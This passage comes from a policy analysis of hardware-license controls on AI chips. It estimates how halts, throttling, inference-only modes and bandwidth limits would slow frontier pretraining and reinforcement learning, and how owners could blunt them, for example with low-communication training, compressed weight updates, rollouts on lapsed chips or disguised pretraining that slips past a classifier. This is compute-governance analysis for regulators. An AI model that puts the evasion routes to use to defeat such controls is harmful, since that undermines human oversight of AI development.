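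Newer frontier models have probably widened the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in frontier training grows about fivefold a year, so a frontier run a year after Grok 4 might have used about 5,000 times as much as Covenant-72B (own arithmetic). Training runs over the internet have grown faster, about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up after about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to keep up that pace.

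#### Reinforcement learning

Slow links are less of a problem for reinforcement learning, in which most of the chips may do nothing but generate rollouts. Prime Intellect, an American company, trained the 32-billion-weight model INTELLECT-2 this way, using rollouts from more than 800 contributors. The chips that generated rollouts did about four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model, according to Epoch AI.

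Rollouts are quick to send even over slow links, but the chips that generate them also need fresh copies of the model. Developers often allow rollouts from a version two to five updates old. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight is 1,000 GB, so a rack limited to 10 million bytes a second could load only six new versions a week. If the training cluster updated the model every ten minutes, each version would be nearly 170 updates old by the time it finished loading (own arithmetic). An owner might avoid this by sending only the compressed changes between versions.

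### Memory and the number of groups

DiLoCo needs each group of accelerators to hold a complete copy of the model during training. By the earlier memory arithmetic, a rack of 72 recent accelerators has just enough memory to do this for a model with a trillion weights, and a server with eight older ones has enough for about 40 billion.

An owner with a larger model could split it between groups, but the groups would then have to exchange intermediate results throughout every step. Avraham and colleagues made this work over the internet for Pluralis-8B. They divided the model into seven stages and compressed the data passed between them by a factor of about 100. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, and most had consumer graphics cards. The model came close to one the researchers trained in a single cluster.

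Splitting a model may become easier as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the computing within each stage, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting. However, no published run has split a frontier-sized model over slow links, and the 37% loss of efficiency in Pluralis-8B was for a model that would fit on one server.

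The other condition is that there aren't too many groups. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one group to eight reduced quality as much as using 1.5 times less computing. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as ordinary training, and 1,400 racks would need about four times as much (own arithmetic).

Restricting chips to smaller groups therefore also makes low-communication training less efficient. If chips with lapsed licenses could communicate only within eight-chip servers, a cluster of 100,000 chips would split into 12,500 groups, and the efficiency penalty would be more than sixfold (own arithmetic). Most of those groups would also be too small to hold a frontier model.

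These penalties are rough guesses. Google found no clear loss with eight groups, perhaps because it merged updates in a better way, so the real penalty may be lower. It could also be higher, because none of the DiLoCo-style runs in the table had more than 20 groups. Covenant-72B's training stalled late in the run until the developers made the outer steps smaller, which suggests larger runs may bring new problems.

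### Do these methods defeat link limits?

Ansari cites a warning from Ramiah and colleagues that networking restrictions are "increasingly questionable", because developers can now spread large-scale training over links with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Ansari considers this the strongest skeptical argument in the literature on hardware controls.

Cutting communication a hundredfold would defeat a restriction that left chips with 1% of their normal bandwidth, but with 0.01%, exchanges would still take 100 times too long. The skeptics are therefore right about limits like the H800's and about much stricter ones. For a limit near the speed of a home internet connection, their case would depend on combining stronger compression with longer intervals between exchanges at a scale nobody has tried.

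Other researchers doubt that the methods are ready. O'Gara and colleagues treat fast communication between accelerators as a key requirement for training the best models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says it is unclear how far low-communication training can keep up with training at the largest companies. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that decentralized training does not yet pose a severe problem for policy.

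Much of this reassurance concerns volunteers and small companies, who have few chips as well as slow links, whereas the owner of a lapsed frontier cluster would still have 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's conclusion that internet training won't catch up this decade depends on the shortage of chips. Epoch AI expects that bandwidth won't limit the size of internet runs "anytime soon", so its analysis is a poor reason to trust a license that only restricts links when it lapses.

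The owner would still be worse off than a company that spreads its training over several sites by choice. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company might divide a very large run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, each a large cluster with fast internal links. A lapse that left only the links within a rack would create over 1,000 small groups, making it much harder to maintain training quality and handle the traffic between groups. A restriction that kept whole buildings connected would be far too weak, because each building could serve as one of those large clusters.

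A regulator could also respond to better methods by tightening the bandwidth limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that under a strict limit, ordinary training spends more than 99% of its time on communication. A method that halves the traffic therefore almost doubles the speed, and the regulator would have to halve the permitted bandwidth to compensate.

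A regulator can lower the rack limit only so far before it interferes with inference. If the limit fell from 10 million bytes a second to 100,000, loading a trillion-weight model would use up 16 weeks of the allowance, and the rack could send out only 25,000 tokens a second. A limit on outgoing data alone would interfere less, because inference sends out mostly text, while training has to send out updates. To hold the compressed run in the example to about a tenth of its normal speed, the regulator could allow each rack about 500,000 bytes a second of outgoing data. That is enough for a chatbot, at 125,000 tokens a second, but not for a service that produces video (own arithmetic). If developers then made the updates ten times smaller, the same limit would hardly slow the training.

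## How much frontier training each mode leaves possible

A rack behind slow links can still generate text, and so can a chip in an inference-only mode. Developers now use generated text to train frontier models, so lapsed chips under either restriction could help train a new model. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts at problems. The training runs discussed so far were mostly pretraining, but much of reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to generate those attempts.

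### The share of training that is inference

Reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. The chips use the current model to generate several answers, or rollouts, to each problem in a batch.
2. A program scores the answers, for example by comparing them with a known solution or by running tests on code.
3. The training software adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely.
4. The chips that generate rollouts load the new weights, and the loop starts again.

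The first step is inference and the third is training. Scoring can take very little time. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), scoring took about 11 seconds across 150 rounds of the loop.

In a common method called GRPO, each answer's effect on the weights depends on how it compares with the other answers to the same problem:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

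If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58 (own arithmetic). If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore often generate more rollouts than they use, which increases the amount of inference.

Rollouts usually take most of the time in each training round because a model has to write its tokens one after another, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. In the paper's own tests, rollouts took 49% of the time on a workload with fairly short answers and 58% on one with longer reasoning.

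The length of the answers explains much of this variation. In *History Rhymes* (2025), rollouts took 84–91% of the time for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. For the two models in *CantoneseLLM v2*, the share was only 23–37% in the first stage but 81–87% in a later stage with longer answers. Faster text generation could lower these shares. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), rollouts took 65–72% of the time before a faster method shortened them by up to 44%, while weight updates took about as long as before.

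These are shares of time, which can differ greatly from shares of operations. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so rollouts would account for only a quarter of the operations if the software trained on each one once (own arithmetic). But the share of chip time matters more here, because an owner needs enough chips for each part of the loop, however efficiently they run. For long answers, about 80% is a reasonable figure for rollouts' share of chip time, and it matches the division of resources in Beam's reinforcement learning.

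The share of a frontier model's total training that is inference is much less certain. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog post, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute for Composer 1.5's reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model. This is a secondhand claim about one model. If pretraining and reinforcement learning took equal chip time, and rollouts took 80% of the reinforcement learning time, 40% of the training would be inference (own arithmetic).

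Developers also run models to create synthetic training data and to evaluate new versions. Denain and Wu estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. They don't break this down further, so it is unclear how much was inference. A chip limited to inference could produce the synthetic data and run the evaluations, but it could not run the experiments that train a model.

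Training data can also come from models running on somebody else's chips. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. A chatbot running on chips with lapsed licenses could likewise supply training data to a company with valid ones, even if the chatbot's owner didn't intend it.

### Rollouts from scattered chips

The chips that generate rollouts don't have to be near the chips that update the model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a Prime Intellect training run in which scattered contributors generated the rollouts. Relay servers sent each new version of the model from a central cluster to the contributors, and validators checked samples of the rollouts to make sure contributors had used the right weights.

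Sending the 62 GB of weights to everyone took 14 minutes on average. To avoid waiting, contributors worked with weights from at least two rounds earlier. A preliminary test on a much smaller model had found no harm from delays of up to four rounds. The central cluster needed about 22 minutes for its part of each round, so it rarely had to wait for new rollouts.

As mentioned earlier, the ratio of rollout computing to update computing was roughly four to one. If that ratio counts operations actually performed, the cluster would have trained on less than a tenth of the generated tokens (own arithmetic). Jaghouar and colleagues did discard many rollouts that taught the model nothing, but they may also have counted the chips' capacity instead of the work the chips did.

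The finished model was only slightly better than the starting model. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. The starting model had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, which may explain the small gain. The run is therefore stronger evidence that scattered chips can do the training than that they can produce a much better model.

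For its successor, a model with 106 billion weights, the same company used a single cluster of 512 H200s. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) assigned 44 servers to rollouts and 16 to updates, so about 73% of the chips in the loop did inference (own arithmetic). Each rollout server worked independently, and total output grew in proportion to the number of servers. This independence makes rollouts hard to restrict by cutting links.

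The main obstacle for larger models is sending out the new weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that most of this traffic is unnecessary. Reinforcement learning updates are tiny, and the 16-bit format that chips commonly use for inference rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight, so about 99% of the weights in that format are the same after an update. Sending only the changed weights reduced a transfer for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 GB to 140 MB, and the receiving chips still got exactly the same weights.

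*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the same effect to train models of 4 to 14 billion weights on chips in up to four regions of the world, at within about 9% of the speed of a single data center. It also describes Cursor's Composer 2, a model with just over a trillion weights that used GPUs in three regions for its reinforcement learning. Those regions may have had far faster connections than a lapsed rack would.

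In the earlier example, a rack limited to 10 million bytes a second could load only six versions of a trillion-weight model a week. If a hundredfold saving also worked at that size, each new version would be about 10 GB and arrive in 17 minutes (own arithmetic). A round of INTELLECT-3's training took about 25 minutes, so the rack could keep up. However, some methods need nearly current weights and can't tolerate even short delays. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) gives the example of distillation, in which one model learns from another.

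### What a few licensed chips could do

Suppose a developer plans a reinforcement learning stage that would use 100,000 chips for 100 days, with 80,000 generating rollouts and 20,000 updating the model. Then the licenses on 95,000 of the chips lapse, and those chips switch to an inference-only mode that works perfectly. The 5,000 licensed chips can do all the updates in 400 days if 20,000 of the lapsed chips generate the rollouts. Without the lapsed chips, the licensed chips would need 2,000 days to do both jobs (own arithmetic).

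Inference-only chips could therefore make an owner's reinforcement learning about five times faster than it would be on the licensed chips alone. In this example, another 75,000 lapsed chips would still be free to serve customers or create synthetic data. The speedup could grow, because Jaghouar and colleagues expect inference to take a larger share as models work on harder problems and fewer of their attempts succeed.

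The owner would still need a pretrained model, and 5,000 chips would be far too few to train a frontier one. But the owner could start with a model that another company had published, as INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 both did.

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning alone could improve such a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. He estimates that using about 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning improves a model as much as using 100 times as much computing when it answers questions. Epoch AI replies that this estimate rests on limited data. If Ord is right, spare rollout capacity is worth less to the owner than the fivefold speedup suggests.

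A regulator who also wanted to block rollouts would have trouble distinguishing them from ordinary service. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a system called ROSE that uses chips from a customer-facing service as extra rollout capacity, so the same chips can do both. Hiding the model's internal probabilities from the owner wouldn't help much either. The training software uses those probabilities, but Jaghouar and colleagues recalculated them on the central cluster.

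A better target is the constant supply of new weights. A chip that accepted only approved models would reject each new version, though it could still create synthetic data with an approved one. A chip that accepted one new model a day would be useful for training for only part of the day. If rounds took 25 minutes and the training tolerated delays of up to eight rounds, each version would be fresh enough for 200 minutes, or 14% of the day (own arithmetic). Most chatbots could run under that limit. Enforcing it would be as difficult as locking the weights.

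### One cluster under each restriction

For pretraining, a simple formula gives the time that a cluster needs:

time = *C* / (*N* × *P* × *u* × *s*)

*C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of chips and *P* the peak speed of each chip. *u* is utilization, the share of peak speed the job achieves, and *s* is the share of normal speed that a restriction leaves.

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose an owner runs 100,000 chips at 40% utilization, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, close to an H100's. Without a restriction, a run of that size would take 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 145 days (own arithmetic, like all the results for this cluster).

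Assuming 40% utilization may be optimistic. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining on H800s, which have slower links between chips than H100s. At 25%, the same run would take 231 days, and every delay below would grow in proportion.

A full halt stops the training run. Throttling every part of the job to half speed stretches the run to 290 days. At a tenth of normal speed it takes about four years, and at RAND's 1% about 40 years.

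A cap on arithmetic alone would probably slow the run less. Suppose the chips work at peak speed 40% of the time and wait for data the rest of the time. If the restriction slows their arithmetic tenfold but leaves the waiting time unchanged, a step that normally takes ten seconds takes 46, and the run finishes in under two years. Real clusters are somewhere between this case and a full tenfold slowdown. Duty cycling would come closer to the intended speed because it also interrupts the exchange of data.

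The difference is larger for reinforcement learning. Writing answers depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and *SortedRL* (2026) notes that rollouts do too. Suppose an arithmetic cap slows updates tenfold but doesn't slow rollouts. Rollouts in the 100-day stage then still need 8 million chip-days, but updates need 20 million instead of 2 million. If the owner moves chips from rollouts to updates, the stage takes 280 days, compared with 1,000 if everything ran at a tenth of its speed. In practice it would take somewhat longer than 280 days, because writing many answers at once also requires a lot of arithmetic.

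An inference-only mode stops pretraining if the chip can recognize it. If the owner successfully disguises the pretraining, the slowdowns that Gargiulo and Kulp measured would stretch the run to between 200 and 470 days. A mode that usually works but fails against a clever disguise would therefore be a weaker barrier than a cap at a tenth of normal speed.

#### Losing the links

With link restrictions, the chips compute as fast as before but wait longer for data. Suppose the owner is training a model with a trillion weights on racks of 72 chips, and each rack has enough memory to hold the model during training.

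The mildest restriction leaves ten buildings of 10,000 chips each, connected by links of 100 gigabits a second. With the exchange times given earlier, low-communication training would finish the run in about 154 days. Based on the penalty that Epoch AI cites for eight groups, any loss of quality from splitting the cluster could raise this to about 230 days.

If the chips keep only the fast links within each rack and 10 million bytes a second beyond it, training with compressed exchanges is about 11 times slower. Dividing the work among 1,400 groups might also require four times as much computing. The run would then take about 17 years. Nobody has tested this combination of methods at this scale, so that estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. A rack working alone would need about 550 years.

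Based on the earlier memory figures, a server with eight older chips doesn't have enough memory to train the model, and nobody has split a model this large over slow links. A chip with no links could train only small models.

Reinforcement learning is harder to stop this way because only the updates need heavy traffic. Without licensed chips, the owner would have to spread the updates over about 280 racks. Miahi and Belilovsky developed a version of DiLoCo for this purpose that sends only the changes large enough to affect the next calculation. Scaled up to a trillion weights, their method would require each rack to send about 230 GB after every eight updates, which would take six and a half hours at the rack limit. Downloading the merged result would take another 14 hours if it covered the whole model at 4 bits per weight.

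At INTELLECT-3's pace, eight updates take 200 minutes, so the exchanges would make the stage about seven times longer, stretching it to roughly two years. If the owner had 20,000 licensed chips with fast links to one another, those chips could do the updates while the lapsed racks generated rollouts, and the stage would still take 100 days.

Much of the owner's research could also continue. In a year, one rack could perform about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, just below the 10<sup>24</sup> limit on new training runs set by the international agreement described earlier. An owner with 1,400 racks could run 1,400 experiments of that size at once.

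### Larger fleets

An owner could offset a tenfold slowdown by using ten times as many chips and finish the run in 145 days. The largest companies could realistically have a million accelerators. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An owner with fewer chips could rent more, unless the licenses on the rented chips had lapsed too. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

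More chips would help less against link restrictions, because they would add groups without shortening each exchange. They wouldn't help at all against a full halt already in effect.

The number of chips an owner has could matter a great deal before its spare licenses run out. Suppose owners may store four weeks of spare licenses, as in the earlier example of a general pause. An owner with 100,000 chips could complete about a fifth of the run in those four weeks. An owner with a million could complete the whole run in about 15 days, if the chips worked together as efficiently as in the smaller cluster. A reserve that is safe for a small company might therefore be much too generous for a large one, so a regulator would have to set the reserve according to the size of the largest fleet.

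### When only some licenses lapse

If the licenses on half the chips lapse and those chips halt, the other half can finish the pretraining run in 290 days. Throttling the unlicensed chips to a tenth of their speed instead would shorten this to 263 days at best, and only if the owner gave them less work so that they didn't hold up the rest. When many chips still have licenses, the choice between a halt and severe throttling hardly affects pretraining.

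The choice matters more for reinforcement learning. The table assumes that an inference-only mode works perfectly and that rollouts need 80% of the chips:

| Share of chips lapsed | Pretraining on licensed chips | Reinforcement learning, lapsed chips halted | Reinforcement learning, lapsed chips inference-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| 10% | 161 days | 111 days | 100 days |
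| 50% | 290 days | 200 days | 100 days |
| 80% | 2 years | 500 days | 100 days |
| 95% | 8 years | 5.5 years | 400 days |

Under an inference-only mode, a regulator would have to let more than 80% of the licenses lapse before reinforcement learning slowed at all. Exemptions would be especially risky under this mode. If a regulator renewed a fifth of a company's licenses so it could continue some scientific work, the company could run updates on those chips and rollouts on the rest.

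### A month or a year

A one-month halt delays the pretraining run by a month, plus the time to restart it. Running at half speed for that month delays it by 15 days, and running at a tenth of normal speed delays it by 27 days.

If the restriction begins on the first day of the run and lasts a year, a halt delays the finish by a year. At a tenth of normal speed, the owner completes about 37 days' worth of work that year, so the delay is still about 11 months. At half speed, the run finishes in 290 days, before the restriction ends.

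How far a delay sets a company back depends on whether its competitors are delayed too. The fivefold yearly growth in frontier training mentioned earlier is about 14% a month, so a company that lost one month on its own could probably catch up. After a year, its rivals' training runs might be five times as large as its own. If a pause applied to every company, none would lose ground this way, although those with large stores of spare licenses might gain some.

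Owners could also rearrange their work around a short lapse. If the lapsed chips could still run inference, a company that expected its licenses back in a month could use the time to generate synthetic data and evaluate old models. It would have had to do that work eventually, so the lapse might delay its training by much less than a month. An inference-only mode would put little pressure on the company unless the lapse outlasted the useful inference work it had to do.

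### Combined restrictions

Combining two restrictions doesn't necessarily multiply their effects. In the example with 1,400 racks, each round of compressed training takes about 5,000 seconds of computing and 50,000 seconds of exchanges. Throttling the chips to a tenth of their speed raises the computing time to 50,000 seconds, which less than doubles the length of the round and extends the run from 17 years to about 32. The increase is this small because link loss already leaves the chips idle for most of each round, and throttling lengthens only the computing.

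Combining link loss with throttling is more useful as insurance. If a developer made the exchanges almost instantaneous, unthrottled racks could finish the run in about 19 months, including the penalty for 1,400 groups, while throttled racks would still need about 16 years. Throttling also slows small training runs within a rack, which link loss doesn't affect, but it would slow the services that link loss was supposed to spare.

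Combining an arithmetic cap with an inference-only mode would interfere less with those services, and users would notice the cap mainly when they submitted long documents. If a disguised training run got past the classifier, a tenfold slowdown would stretch it from 200–470 days to 5–13 years. Rollouts would continue almost as before, so a regulator worried about reinforcement learning would also need to limit how often the chips could load new weights.

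The final table shows what happens when all 100,000 licenses lapse and stay lapsed. The last column doesn't include protection against tampering, which every restriction needs.

| At lapse | Pretraining (normally 145 days) | Reinforcement learning (normally 100 days) | Ordinary inference | What the chip must detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Stops | Stops | Stops | That it has no valid license |
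| All work at half speed | 290 days | 200 days | Half speed | That it has no valid license |
| All work at a tenth of normal speed | 4 years | 2.7 years | A tenth of normal speed | That it has no valid license |
| Arithmetic at a tenth of normal speed | 2 to 4 years | 280 days or more | Slow for long prompts, otherwise little affected | That it has no valid license |
| Inference-only mode | Stops, or 200 to 470 days if disguised | Updates stop, rollouts continue | Normal, apart from false alarms | Whether a job is training |
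| Links only within each building, plus 100 gigabits a second between buildings | 154 to 230 days | About 100 days | Normal | Which chips are in its building, and how much data leaves |
| Links only within each rack, plus 10 million bytes a second | About 17 years | About 2 years | Normal for text, limited for video | Which chips are in its rack, and how much data leaves |
| Links only within each eight-chip server | No demonstrated method for a trillion weights | Rollouts continue if the compressed model fits, updates as for pretraining | Normal for models that fit on eight chips | Which chips are in its server |
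| No links to other chips | Only small models | Only small models | Only models that fit on one chip | That it has no valid license |
| Links only within each rack, all work at a tenth of normal speed | About 32 years | More than 4 years | A tenth of normal speed | Which chips are in its rack, and how much data leaves |
| Full operation with a report | 145 days | 100 days | Normal | That it has no valid license, and whether its report got through |
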